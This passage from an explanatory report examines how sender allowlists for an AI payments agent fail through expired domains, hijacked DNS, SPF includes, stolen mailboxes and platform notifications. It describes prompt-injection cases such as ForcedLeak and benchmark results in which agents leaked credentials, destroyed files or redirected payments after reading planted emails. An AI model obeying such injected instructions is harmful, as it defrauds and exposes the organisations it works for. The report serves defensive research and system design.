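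Miramirkhani and colleagues did much of this set-up for 201 expired domains in *Domains Do Change Their Spots* (2022). They pointed the domains at their own DNS servers, published mail and address records that covered every subdomain, and obtained valid certificates for encrypted web connections. Encryption protects traffic between a visitor and the domain's current holder, so it did not stop the researchers, as the new owners, from reading what arrived.

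A new owner also receives mail meant for the old one. Schultz's *Domain dumpster diving* describes a Massachusetts bank that was sold and whose domain lapsed. The security group Cisco Talos found that the domain still received messages from a Federal Reserve Bank mailing list and personal mail for a former employee. In Belgium, the ethical hacker Inti De Ceukelaire bought 107 expired domains for €8 each. The domains had belonged to police zones, hospitals and other public services, and gave him access to 848 professional email addresses, according to Outpost24's *How to track down your expired domain names before hackers do*.

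With access to incoming mail, the thief can exchange messages with the payments agent. The agent answers suppliers' questions about past payments, so the thief can ask which invoices are outstanding and then send one that fits an open order. The thief can also ask the agent to change the bank details on file. Old accounts are exposed too, because many websites will send a password reset to whoever controls the address. PyPI (2025), the main public repository of Python software, now withdraws verification from an email address once its domain enters the redemption period, and had done so for over 1,800 addresses by August 2025.

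A similar deception has also worked on people. In *The Abandoned Side of the Internet*, Schlamp, Gustafsson and colleagues (2014) describe LinkTel, a company that had stopped operating but still held blocks of internet addresses. An attacker re-registered LinkTel's expired domain and so gained control of the email addresses listed as the company's contacts in a public database. An internet provider presumably checked the attacker's email address against that database. It accepted the attacker as LinkTel and connected the address blocks.

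The attacker used them for several months, partly to send spam. When the real owner revived the business and complained, the provider at first refused to act, because the owner couldn't disprove the attacker's claim. The payments firm might face the same problem if the old supplier reported the fraud from a new domain, because its allowlist would still include the domain the thief now holds and not the supplier's new one.

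### Counting domains that change hands

Several research groups have tried to find out how common cases like LinkTel are. Lever and colleagues compared three collections of domains from 2009 to 2015. The first contained 179 million expired domains, which they found mostly by comparing successive copies of the lists of active names that registries publish. The second contained 320,009 domains from eight public blacklists, and the third contained 6.1 million domains that malware had looked up while researchers ran it under observation.

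In the study, 27,758 domains, or 8.7% of all the blacklisted ones, appeared on a blacklist only after they had expired and changed hands. Malware looked up a partly overlapping group of 238,279 domains after they expired. The blacklist cases rose from 784 in 2009 through 2012 combined to more than 9,000 in 2014 alone.

The smaller number is more reliable because people curated the blacklists, whereas malware can contact a domain for many reasons. Lever and colleagues call such contact an indicator of abuse, not a guarantee. Only 1.4% of the domains in the malware group ever appeared on a public blacklist. The researchers connect this with the difficulty of discovering a change of owner, which also leaves once-harmless domains on allowlists. But the low figure could equally mean that many domains in the malware group were not used for abuse.

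Even a blacklisted domain may not have been a case of stolen trust, since a spammer might have bought the expired name because it was cheap or short and never used its history. The two groups together make up about one in 680 of all 179 million expired domains.

So and colleagues asked whether a person with little money could get domains that systems still depend on. Drop-catchers look for names that are short, memorable or popular with web users, and can spend large sums on them. A domain that only software contacts may be worthless to them but very valuable to an attacker, so the researchers looked for expired domains that computers had looked up more than a million times and registered those that drop-catchers had not taken.

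The researchers obtained 201 domains in 2019 for $1,464.64, an average of $7.29 each. In the main phase, they lost about a quarter of the domains they had chosen to other buyers. To separate real visitors left over from a domain's earlier use from bots that probe every machine on the internet, they also ran 52 servers with no domain name and treated anyone who contacted those servers as a bot.

Over four months the domains received about 651 million requests. On more than 95% of the domains, bots accounted for over 95% of the visiting IP addresses. A handful of domains received very different traffic. One had belonged to a service that monitors computer labs for many universities, and the service's software was still sending it reports. Two had belonged to a security company that used them to capture traffic from infected machines. In several cases the leftover traffic showed no sign of fading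 by the end of the study.

One domain attracted mainly email traffic, from 580 internet addresses. The researchers ran no mail service, so they didn't learn what the messages were about. The study shows that drop-catchers miss some useful domains, which almost anyone can then afford to register. The researchers didn't test how other people's systems would treat mail sent from their new domains, so the study doesn't show how many allowlists would have accepted that mail.

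The most recent count comes from Infoblox, which compares newly created domains with its record of names it has seen before. In the first half of 2026, it found an average of 50,400 re-registrations a day in generic top-level domains, nearly 20% of all registrations there. In .com the share was 24.5%. Including the country domains it could track, the total was around 65,000 a day.

This count leaves out domains that changed hands before deletion, since those keep their old creation dates. It also includes many harmless purchases, some of them by security researchers, including Infoblox's own. Infoblox usually couldn't tell why a buyer wanted a domain, because privacy services hide many owners and an investor's domain can look much like one in ordinary use.

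### The risk from one supplier's domain

The Infoblox figure means that about one in five newly registered domains has had an owner before. It isn't the chance that someone will register supplier.example if it lapses. Estimating that would require knowing what share of expired domains are registered again.

Lauinger and colleagues followed 6.5 million expired domains for between three and ten months and found that 16.5% were re-registered. In *Panning for gold.com* (2018), Miramirkhani, Barron and colleagues tracked 28 million expiring domains over nine months and found that buyers re-registered about 10%, mostly on the day of release. The domains re-registered immediately had an average age of 49 months, compared with 32 months for those nobody registered, so an established supplier's domain is probably somewhat more attractive to buyers than the average domain.

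For the payments firm, a rough calculation would multiply three probabilities:

P(attack) = P(lapse) × P(new owner, given a lapse) × P(new owner targets the firm, given a new owner)

The studies by Lauinger, Miramirkhani and their colleagues estimate only the second factor, and they do so for domains in general. The first factor varies widely between suppliers. A supplier that is still trading will usually notice within days that its email has stopped, and still has weeks to renew the domain. One that has gone out of business may have nobody left to pay the renewal fee. The 50 entries on the firm's list were all active suppliers when the clerk typed them, but some will have closed or merged since, and those entries are the main concern.

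Nobody has measured the third factor. According to Miramirkhani and colleagues, speculators registered 69% of the caught domains they studied, and a speculator has no reason to send anyone an invoice. But blacklists are bad at finding the kind of abuse that would hurt the payments firm, because a thief who sends three careful invoices to one company is unlikely to be listed.

The factors also depend on each other once an attacker has a target in mind. Someone who learns that the firm still trusts supplier.example will wait for that domain to expire rather than buy expired domains at random. They may face no competition, because a medium-sized supplier's name is of little interest to a drop-catcher. The second factor is then close to 100%, and the price is that of an ordinary registration. None of the surveys measures how often this happens, so they can't provide a realistic value to replace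 the illustrative 1% annual chance used earlier.

### An expired domain on an AI agent's trusted list

In 2025, Noma Security showed how an expired domain on an allowlist could create a vulnerability in Salesforce's Agentforce, an AI agent that works with a company's sales records. Noma called the flaw ForcedLeak, and the allowlist involved was not a list of senders.

Noma started the attack by putting instructions for the agent into a public web form that potential customers, or leads, use to send their details to a company. The instructions stayed in the sales records until an employee asked the agent about that lead, and the agent read them along with everything else. The instructions, which Willison reproduces in *ForcedLeak*, were to say how many leads there were, say what colour red and yellow make, give the leads' email addresses, and finish the answer with an image whose web address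 contained those email addresses.

An image is a convenient way to smuggle data out because the employee's browser fetches it automatically and sends its whole web address to the server that hosts it. Salesforce's Content Security Policy, which tells the browser which domains a page may load material from, would have blocked an image on an unknown server. But the policy still permitted my-salesforce-cms.com, whose registration had lapsed. BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* reports that the researchers bought the domain for $5.

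The list therefore restricted outgoing connections but not who could put text in front of the agent, since anyone could fill in the form. A sender allowlist would have addressed a different part of the attack, but the entry for the expired domain failed in the same way that supplier.example would. According to Noma's report, as quoted by Salesforce Ben, "the expired domain retains its trusted status while being under malicious control".

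Noma told Salesforce about the flaw on 28 July 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, and the case became public on 25 September. It was a demonstration by researchers, not a theft. Salesforce took back control of the domain and, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for the agent's output. That closes the route Noma used, but the new list is also an allowlist, so somebody has to keep every domain on it registered.

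Website owners have had the same problem without any AI involved. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) cites a campaign in which criminals re-registered the domain of an analytics service that had shut down in 2014. More than 40 online shops were still loading code from the domain, which let the criminals steal customers' card details. No standard mechanism warns site administrators, or owners of sender allowlists, when a domain they rely on has expired.

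### Recycled phone numbers and reused account names

Individual email addresses and phone numbers can also pass to someone else. An address at a free-mail provider can stay on an allowlist after its account expires, and So and colleagues cite work by Gruss and colleagues in which attackers could reactivate such addresses. Phone numbers matter for agents that people reach by text message or through apps such as WhatsApp, where the number is often the allowlist entry.

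Lee and Narayanan (2021), in *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers*, sampled 259 numbers that two large US carriers were offering to new subscribers and found that 171 were still tied to existing accounts at popular websites. They also monitored the numbers for a week. Security Intelligence reports that 83% of the sample had belonged to someone before, and that about 10% of those still received sensitive messages for their previous owners.

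In *Phone number recycling creates serious security and privacy risks*, Lee and Narayanan cite an official figure of 35 million US numbers disconnected each year, most of which carriers later reassign. The typical new subscriber has never heard of the agent and will probably never message it. But carriers let customers browse available numbers online, so an attacker could look for one worth having. An allowlist entry for a whole domain exposes more than an entry for one person's number, because the domain's new owner can send trusted messages from any address there.

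Chat usernames can be even weaker identifiers than domains. OSV's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026) describes a flaw in which OpenClaw could match a Telegram sender by username instead of by permanent numeric ID. If a listed person gave up a username and somebody else claimed it, the newcomer would inherit the entry, much like the buyer of an expired domain. NVD's *CVE-2026-53849* describes a later flaw that didn't require the listed person to give up a name. OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.7 could check Discord users by display name, so an attacker only had to change their own display name to one on the list.

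OpenClaw advises owners of personal Telegram bots to list numeric user IDs, which avoid both problems. Email has no equivalent for the payments firm to list. A message from supplier.example carries the domain's name and proof that its current owner authorised the message, but no permanent owner ID that would be different if someone else registered the domain.

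## When attackers take over a domain, mailbox or sending service still in use

An attacker can send mail that matches the allowlist entry for supplier.example while the supplier still has the domain registered and sends real invoices from it. An expired domain usually sends no mail for weeks before a stranger can register it, but if an intruder gets into a supplier's systems, the supplier's mail may continue without interruption.

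Attackers have five main ways to take over a domain, mailbox or sending service that is still in use. In the table, the attacker sends the payments agent an invoice with billing@supplier.example in the From line. An allowlist entry for the whole domain would match in every row.

| What the thief controls | Checks that pass | Would an entry for billing@supplier.example match? | Can the thief read the agent's replies? |
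|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar or DNS account | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Yes | Yes, by redirecting the domain's mail |
| A forgotten subdomain | SPF for the subdomain, and DMARC if alignment is relaxed | Yes | No |
| An expired name in the SPF record | SPF and DMARC | Yes | No |
| An employee's mailbox | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Only from the billing mailbox, unless the mail system lets other users send as "billing" | Only in the billing mailbox |
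| The supplier's account at a bulk-mail service | Usually DKIM and DMARC | Usually | No |

Allowlisting one address instead of the whole domain mainly protects against attackers who control another employee's mailbox. Requiring an aligned DKIM signature protects better against attackers who take over forgotten subdomains or expired domains still listed in SPF records, because they usually don't have a signing key.

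### Registrar and DNS accounts

A thief who gets into the supplier's registrar account can do everything the new owner of an expired domain can do, including publishing a DKIM key and redirecting incoming mail. But the supplier still uses the domain and may notice. If the thief replaces all the DNS records, the supplier's website and email stop working. A more careful thief leaves the existing records alone and adds a single DKIM key, which requires access only to the DNS host account. The supplier's mail then works as before, and the thief's mail passes DMARC too.

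To read the agent's replies, the thief also has to change the record that directs the domain's incoming mail. *DNSpionage* (Bian, 2026) describes a campaign in late 2018 against dozens of government domains across the Middle East. The attackers used compromised DNS servers or administrators' accounts to change the records that direct email, web and remote-access traffic.

In April 2026, an attacker hijacked eth.limo, a gateway to websites named on the Ethereum blockchain. According to eth.limo's post-mortem, the attacker impersonated a member of its team to deceive easyDNS, the company where it managed the domain. The attacker got into the account at about 7 p.m. New York time on 17 April. At 2:23 the next morning, they pointed the domain at different DNS servers, and automated downtime alerts woke eth.limo's staff. easyDNS restored access at 7:49.

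The attacker therefore controlled the account for more than seven hours before setting off an alarm. In that time, an attacker seeking to commit invoice fraud could have added a DKIM key and sent mail without causing any downtime.

DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to DNS records, limited the damage. The registry (the organisation that runs all the names under an ending such as .com) publishes a fingerprint of each domain's signing key. Birge-Lee (2026) explains in *Work at the CA/Browser Forum (DNSSEC Ballot SC-085v2) Directly Mitigating an Attack* that some of the servers that look up DNS records for other machines had stored eth.limo's fingerprint. Those that check signatures would not accept unsigned answers from the attacker's servers. This was partly luck, because the hijacker could have changed the fingerprint too but forgot, as Bortzmeyer (2026) points out in *Hijacking of eth.limo*.

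The payments firm can get the same protection by having its mail server look up records through a service that checks DNSSEC. If a hijacker moves a signed domain to new servers without updating the fingerprint, the lookups fail, the message doesn't get a DMARC pass, and it goes to the clerk. This doesn't help with suppliers that don't sign their domains, or when the thief edits records through the supplier's own DNS host, which will normally sign the thief's changes.

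Six months later, attackers redirected visitors from at least 12 cryptocurrency websites to pages designed to empty the visitors' wallets. CircleID's *DNS Hijacking Campaign Targets 12 Cryptocurrency Sites as Registrar-Level Compromise Investigated* reports that one victim, Kintsu, traced the hijack to the registrar level and called it a supply-chain attack beyond its control. Attention centred on two domain sellers, Vercel Domains and Name.com, but nobody had confirmed the entry point or a common cause. Cryptocurrency sites attract these attacks because a few hours of their web traffic can be worth a lot of money. A supplier's domain is worth less to most thieves, but an attacker who can redirect its website can usually also authorise mail from that domain.

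Even a domain's owner can have trouble identifying every company with access to it. In November 2026 easyDNS had another intrusion, this time into its own account at Amazon's cloud service. easyDNS (2026) reported that someone had used Amazon keys that customers had stored with it for an integration with Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. It found no operational effect on any customer's domains, DNS or email, although the breach went beyond the keys. If a supplier uses this integration, both easyDNS and Amazon could change its DNS records, and the payments firm is unlikely to know that either is involved.

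Attackers can also target the registry. Arghire (2026), in *Google Domains Impacted by Recent ccTLD Hijacks*, reports that hackers hijacked the country endings .gh, .sl and .as (Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa) and obtained web certificates for several Google domains. A strong password on a registrar account does not protect against this. An attacker who controls an ending can redirect any domain under it, so a firm with ten allowlisted suppliers under that ending could have ten compromised entries on the same day.

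### Subdomain takeover and SubdoMailing

Suppose a web agency once ran an online shop for supplier.example. The supplier used a DNS entry called a CNAME record to make old-shop.supplier.example an alias for the agency's domain, shop-agency.example. The agency has since closed and its domain has lapsed, but nobody deleted the alias. An attacker who registers shop-agency.example controls the answers to DNS lookups for old-shop.supplier.example, including the SPF record.

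The thief can put that subdomain in the envelope sender, send mail as billing@supplier.example, and pass DMARC under relaxed alignment. The thief can't normally add a DKIM key, because the key has to be published at a longer name that the alias doesn't cover. If the supplier had instead delegated the whole subdomain to the agency's DNS servers, the thief could publish a key too.

Many subdomain takeovers are less useful for sending mail. If the alias points to an abandoned page at a large hosting company, an attacker can claim the page and change what visitors see, but can't edit the hosting company's DNS records. That is enough to run a convincing scam page, but not to write an SPF record.

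The thief can also put the subdomain in the From line, as in offers@old-shop.supplier.example. This address matches an entry for supplier.example only if the software applies the entry to subdomains. Excluding subdomains is sensible, but it doesn't stop an invoice with billing@supplier.example in the From line.

The online security company Guardio (2024) found a campaign of this sort, which it named SubdoMailing. The campaign had compromised over 8,000 domains of well-known organisations, including MSN, VMware, McAfee, The Economist, Cornell University and eBay. SecurityWeek's *Domains Once Owned by Major Firms Help Millions of Spam Emails Bypass Security* gives the figure as roughly 8,800 domains with over 13,000 subdomains, which together sent about five million emails a day. The number of domains was growing by hundreds daily. The group behind the campaign, which Guardio called ResurrecAds,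 had been active since at least late 2022, more than a year before Guardio's announcement in February 2024.

Five million emails a day across 13,000 subdomains is an average of about 385 per subdomain. An established company could easily send that many, which may have helped the campaign escape notice.

Red Sift's *The complete guide to SubdoMailing* (2025) describes the technique as exploiting gaps in DMARC's safeguards. The SubdoMailing campaign sent bulk spam and phishing rather than carefully chosen invoices, and its named victims were mostly large organisations with many old, easily forgotten subdomains. A medium-sized supplier probably has fewer such subdomains. But the campaign depended on domain names that people and filters already trusted, which are the ones administrators are most likely to put on an allowlist.

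The supplier can fix the problem by deleting the alias. Meanwhile, the payments firm can protect itself by applying strict alignment to every supplier, whatever the supplier's DMARC record specifies. An invoice with bounces@mail.supplier.example in its envelope would then need a DKIM signature for supplier.example itself. Some genuine invoices won't have one and will go to the clerk.

### Expired names inside SPF records

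If supplier.example's SPF record includes newsletter.example's, the owner of newsletter.example can authorise new servers to send mail as supplier.example without asking the supplier. Companies use these "includes" so that they don't have to update their own records each time a mail service changes its servers, which happens often.

*Lazy Gatekeepers* measured how much permission domains inherit this way, using records from 12.8 million domains collected between January and May 2023. Just over half had an SPF record, and 67% of those used at least one include. Around 2.5 million domains had inherited permission for more than 100,000 addresses through an include, while only about 10,000 had written such large ranges into their own records. Most records had no more than one include at the top level, but some led through ten or more. According to the study, the owners probably did not know about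 everything they had included.

The researchers also rented web space from five hosting companies, for about €30 in total, to see whether a stranger could use these permissions. At four of the five, they could send mail that passed SPF as the domains of other customers. This exposed 26,095 domains, including those of political parties, health insurers and banks. A single hosting company accounted for nearly all of them. The researchers did this without breaking into anything, because the domains' SPF records already authorised the machines on which they had rented space.

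The problem is worse when the name has expired. In 36,743 cases, an SPF record referred to a name that did not exist in the DNS. If the name belongs to a lapsed domain, an attacker can register the domain and publish an SPF record at that name listing their own server. Every domain that includes the name in its SPF record then authorises that server. The attacker can put supplier.example in both the envelope and the From line, and the message will pass SPF and even strict alignment.

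Some of the 36,743 names must be typing errors, or missing subdomains of domains that their owners still hold, so a thief couldn't register all of them. The figure is therefore an upper limit, equal to about 0.5% of the domains with an SPF record. If the firm's 50 suppliers were typical of those domains, the chance that at least one had such a reference in its record would be at most 22%.

A dead name can stay in an SPF record for years because a receiving server reads the record in order and stops at the first match. If the supplier's real mail servers come first, its own mail passes before the server reaches the dead name. For *Lazy Gatekeepers*, researchers emailed almost 112,000 notices to operators about other kinds of SPF error, but not about the group that included dead names. Two weeks later, operators had fixed only 6,931 of the 211,018 errors in the study, so waiting for suppliers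 to correct their records is unreliable.

Attackers also use includes for convenience. DomainTools' *Industrial Spam Network* describes a spammer's domain whose SPF record led, in February 2024, to several other domains and hundreds of addresses. By October the spammer had replaced these with two names at a dynamic DNS service, which makes it easy to change the address behind a name. A thief who controlled a name in the supplier's SPF record could similarly switch servers without changing the record again. Blocking the first server that sent a forged invoice would achieve little, but requiring an aligned DKIM signature would stop mail from all of them.

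### Stolen mailboxes

An attacker who has the billing clerk's password, or has tricked the clerk into approving a login, sends mail through the supplier's own mail system, which adds the usual DKIM signature. SPF also passes, both results align strictly, and no DNS record has changed. The stricter settings that help with subdomains and SPF records don't help here, because the only difference from a genuine message is who wrote it.

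This is probably the most common of the five problems. In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) examined 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations had sent between April and October 2018. They found 154 hijacked accounts, in 33 organisations, that had sent phishing mail to new recipients. Some of the 92 organisations were included because they had already reported such attacks. Among those chosen at random, 14% had at least one incident in the seven months.

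If that rate applied to the payments firm's 50 suppliers, about seven would have a hijacked mailbox in any seven-month period. Even at a tenth of that rate, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one supplier would. The sample was small (69 organisations picked at random, all customers of one security company), and many businesses have strengthened their logins since 2018. Even so, the result suggests that the illustrative 1% annual chance of compromise per entry is too low when compromise includes stolen mailboxes.

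These attackers typically sent a generic message about a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account, with a link to a fake login page. More than 94% wrote to over 100 people. Only 13 of the 180 incidents used content specific to the recipient or organisation, and only 40 of the 1,902 emails involved a fake wire transfer or a malicious attachment.

But about 59% of the recipients were outside the hijacked account's organisation. In 44 of the 154 accounts, the attacker contacted at least a third of the people the owner had emailed in the previous month. If an attacker had the billing clerk's mailbox, the payments agent would be among those contacts.

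Targeted fraud is less common but causes larger losses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counted 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion. Only investment fraud cost more. Bank transfers accounted for 86% of the reported transactions. The average loss works out at about $123,000 per complaint, compared with $20,699 for internet crime as a whole. Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report* lists 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion in losses for 2024.

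These totals include frauds that used forged or lookalike addresses, most of which a sound allowlist with a DMARC requirement would stop, and they leave out victims who never complained to the FBI. They still show that using email to persuade companies to send bank transfers was a large and growing business when people still made most of the decisions.

### Why a reply in an existing thread looks normal

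Comparing each message with the sender's past behaviour is a poor way to detect a compromised mailbox when the attacker replies within an existing conversation.

Suppose the payments agent emails billing@supplier.example on Monday to ask which order an invoice belongs to. The thief, who is already reading the mailbox, replies on Tuesday with the correct order number, says the supplier has changed banks, and asks for this payment to go to the new account.

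A check on the sender's history shows that the address has written to the firm for years. The reply's header contains the identifier of the agent's own message, so mail software puts the reply in the right thread, and the agent's real question is quoted below it. The order number and amount match a real order, and the greeting and signature are copied from the clerk's usual ones. The thief has the same history that the check relies on and can make the message fit it. The only unusual detail is the account number, and honest suppliers sometimes change banks.

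Timing doesn't help much either. Ho and colleagues found that 98% of the incidents happened on weekdays. Of the 165 incidents from accounts in regular use, only 18 fell outside the hours when the owner normally sent mail. In the rest, the times looked like a random draw from the owner's sending times.

Software can also look for changes in writing style. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier system that profiled each employee by timing, message data and style, and raised false alarms on 1% to 10% of messages. That rate is unworkable for a company that sends tens of thousands of emails a day. It might be tolerable for the payments firm, where 100 supplier emails a day would give the clerk one to ten false alarms. But a two-line reply has very little style to measure, and the thief has years of the clerk's emails to copy from or give to a language model.

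Ho and colleagues built a better detector, which caught 87.3% of the known attacks with fewer than four false alarms per million emails. It looked for messages with links and relied heavily on most attackers writing to many people at once. The fraudulent reply to the payments agent has no link and only one recipient. The detector also needs a record of everything the employee sends, which the supplier has but the payments firm doesn't.

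Asking the sender whether a message is genuine can make things worse. In the study, 107 of the hijacked accounts received at least one reply to the phishing mail, and in 27 of these the attacker wrote back to reassure somebody. One typical answer was "Yes, have you checked it yet?" In 30 accounts, the attacker deleted phishing emails or the replies to them within 30 seconds, hiding them from the real owner. If the payments agent emails the billing address to check new bank details, the attacker will reply that they are right, and the agent may take this as confirmation.

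### Compromised bulk-mail accounts

Many suppliers send invoices through an outside service, which holds a key that lets it sign mail for the supplier's domain. An attacker who steals the supplier's password for that service, or the access key used by the supplier's accounting software, can send signed mail without entering any of the supplier's own systems. The service may limit which addresses at the domain the account can use, but billing@supplier.example is likely to be allowed, since real invoices come from it.

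The DKIM signature aligns, so DMARC passes even if SPF fails. A forged invoice comes from the same servers as the genuine ones and can use the same template. The account may also contain past invoices and a customer list, so the attacker may know whom to write to and roughly how much to ask for.

The thief doesn't get the supplier's incoming mail, so if the agent replies to billing@supplier.example, the question reaches the real clerk, who may then discover the fraud. To prevent this, the thief can add a Reply-To line, which directs replies to a different address. DMARC doesn't check that address, so the payments firm should compare it with the allowlist too, and have the agent reply only to an address that matches.

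The supplier might try to limit the damage by giving the service a key only for a subdomain, such as invoices.supplier.example. Under relaxed alignment, a signature for the subdomain still counts for the main domain, so the supplier would have to rely on the service to restrict the From line. If the payments firm applies strict alignment, a thief with this account can't pass as billing@supplier.example. The supplier's genuine invoices would then need the subdomain in their From line, and the firm would need an allowlist entry for it.

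Many domains rely on these services. In 2023, 263,343 of the domains studied in *Lazy Gatekeepers* included the SPF record of Mailchimp, a newsletter service, and 215,497 included that of SendGrid, which sends mail for other companies' software. Another 183,184 inclusions were for Amazon's bulk-mail service. An intruder in one customer's account can send mail as that customer, but an intruder in the service's own systems might be able to impersonate many customers, and several of the firm's 50 suppliers could easily be among them. The study counted permissions to send mail and didn't measure how often either kind of intrusion happens.

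### Genuine notifications with an outsider's text

An attacker can get their own words sent under a trusted name without stealing anything. Suppose several of the firm's suppliers start using the same invoicing platform, which sends every customer's invoices from invoices@platform.example. The clerk adds the platform to the allowlist so that the agent will see the suppliers' invoices.

Anyone can open an account on the platform. A thief signs up as "Supplier Accounts", creates an invoice for the payments firm and types a paragraph addressed to the agent into the notes field. The platform emails the invoice as usual. SPF, DKIM and DMARC all correctly pass, because the platform did send the message. The message matches an allowlist entry for the single sending address as well as an entry for the whole domain. By adding either entry, the firm has in effect allowlisted everyone who can open an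 account.

Other platforms create the same opening. GitHub, the code-hosting site, emails new comments to people who follow a project, and file-sharing and calendar services let users add a message to the invitations they send. In each case, the platform controls the sender's address and an outsider writes part of the body.

An outsider can also use a supplier's help desk to send instructions under the supplier's own name. *Lazy Gatekeepers* found that 114,026 domains had authorised Zendesk, a customer-support service, to send mail for them. If the supplier's help desk has a web form that doesn't check who is filling it in, an outsider can enter the payments agent's address as their own and type instructions for the agent into the question box. The help desk then sends the agent a confirmation that quotes the question. Unlike a DKIM replay, this message goes straight to the agent, so the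 To line is correct.

Allowlisting a single address does help against this attack. The confirmation will probably come from support@supplier.example, so a firm that lists only billing@supplier.example won't pass it to the agent. The supplier can also stop quoting the question in its confirmations, or verify the address before sending anything else to it.

For shared platforms, the firm needs to check something more specific than the sender's address. If a platform provides each customer's permanent account number in a field that customers can't edit, ordinary code can compare that number with a list of the suppliers' accounts. The code can then pass the agent only the invoice number, amount and order number, without the notes. If the platform offers no such field, it is safer to leave the platform off the allowlist and let its invoices go to the clerk.

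## How AI agents respond to malicious messages from trusted senders

When an attacker's message matches an allowlist entry, the software adds it to the model's conversation, and what happens next depends on the model. A person in accounts might hesitate over an odd request from a familiar address. Researchers have tested whether agents act on such requests, mostly by giving OpenClaw or similar software a made-up inbox with a malicious message planted in it. None of the tests hijacked a real supplier's mailbox. The closest ones used the name of a known colleague.

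### Emails that appear to come from a colleague

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) describes the most relevant test for the payments firm. The test used 120 cases set in five kinds of workplace, including a finance team that sends wire transfers. Each workplace had 50 to 60 files, an inbox and four or five named colleagues. The attack reached the agent through an email from a trusted colleague in 40 cases, a web page in another 40, and a skill file in the remaining 40. Skill files hold standing instructions that OpenClaw treats as operating procedures.

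Each case was a 64-turn conversation. For the first 45 turns, the user asked ordinary questions and had the agent read the files. The agent came across the planted material in the next three turns, while processing email or checking sources. The user then asked for reports, drafts and checklists, which gave the agent many chances to do what the attacker wanted, such as copying a password into an email or using a false account number. Wei and colleagues ran each case three times and took the majority result. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action.

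| Model on OpenClaw | Colleague's email | Web page | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.0% | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 37.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 90.0% |

Attacks through email worked better than attacks through web pages against every model, and attacks through skill files worked better still. Wei and colleagues interpret this as a gradient of trust. That is plausible, but the attacks also differed in content, so the gap between email and web pages doesn't measure the effect of a trusted sender alone.

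The samples are also small. The 45% rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes from 18 of 40 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 60%. The researchers had refined the attacks against leading models and discarded designs that failed, so the rates reflect what a patient attacker can achieve against one target. Ordinary bulk phishing would succeed much less often.

The agent software also mattered. Wei and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two other frameworks, Nanobot and NemoClaw, which brought the total to 2,520 runs. Email attacks succeeded in 62.5% of cases on Nanobot and 58.3% on NemoClaw, compared with 45% on OpenClaw. Several of the percentages for Nanobot and NemoClaw are possible with 24 cases per route but not with 40, so the comparison may rest on fewer cases than the number of runs suggests.

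Across all three routes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials to an unauthorised address and never destroyed files, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the destination of a payment or delivery, the action closest to invoice fraud, in roughly a third of cases, and the other models did so in more than half.

Wei and colleagues describe the trusted sender in their email cases as spoofed, so a mail server that required a DMARC pass might have kept these messages from the agent. The results are still relevant to a real takeover because the model receives the same name and address in both cases. An attacker who had taken over the billing clerk's mailbox would have further advantages that the test didn't cover. For example, they could reply in real threads and answer the agent's questions.

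### Familiar names and unfamiliar addresses

In a small experiment, Wei and colleagues varied the sender's familiarity while keeping the attack the same. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on eight cases from the infrastructure workplace, each with five fake secrets for the agent to leak. The agent leaked all 40 secrets when the files included its coworkers' names. It leaked 19 after they replaced every name with a job title, which prevented the agent from matching the email's sender to someone it had read about.

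Eight cases on one model can't establish the size of the effect, and five secrets in the same case aren't independent. But the large drop suggests that the agent treated a familiar name as a form of identity check. The payments agent will have seen the billing clerk's name on years of invoices, so a thief who writes from the clerk's mailbox benefits from that familiarity.

Seniority did not reliably make a request more successful. In the finance workplace, an email from the treasurer asked for data as part of a routine cross-check, and the agent supplied it. When an email from the chief financial officer made a broader request, the agent asked for clarification or left out the sensitive fields. The emails also differed in wording, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rank. Wei and colleagues conclude that agents judge whether a request is plausible for someone in the sender's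 role. If so, allowing only billing@supplier.example blocks the supplier's other employees but still admits the sender whose payment requests are most believable.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rejected email from unknown addresses no matter how the attacker framed it, and refused to send data to anyone outside the workplace's contact list. In effect, the model was applying its own allowlist, which a known contact's hijacked account would pass.

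Other models may be less strict. In *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), researchers at the security company Varonis gave an OpenClaw agent a Gmail inbox full of fake business records and tested it with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. An attacker posing as "Dan", the team lead, wrote from an outside Gmail account and asked for access to a test system during a supposed emergency. The agent searched the mailbox and sent back cloud keys, database connection details and login credentials. In response to another casual email requesting the week's customer export, the agent sent records on 247 customers.

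Both attacks worked even when the agent had instructions to verify the sender's identity before acting. The agent did better against technical tricks, stopping before it granted a malicious app access to its Google account and, with the stricter instructions, immediately refusing a fake gift-card page. Varonis reported the outcome of each scenario but no success rates, so it's unclear how often repeating a scenario would produce the same result.

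An allowlist that compares addresses would have stopped both successful emails, since the outside Gmail account wasn't Dan's. This is a good reason to do the comparison in ordinary code. Wei and colleagues also found in early tests that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much more likely than Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send data to unknown addresses, so a firm that left this check to the model could lose it by switching models.

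### Checking a message against other records

The attacks that failed while Wei and colleagues were developing their benchmark are more encouraging for the payments firm. They first asked openly for credentials by email, and the agent flagged these messages whoever the sender appeared to be. A later email came from the treasurer and gave a new routing number for a wire transfer. The agent compared the number with five local records, which matched each other but not the email, and flagged the message as likely business email compromise. Planting a file with the false number also failed, because the agent noticed that it didn't match the other records.

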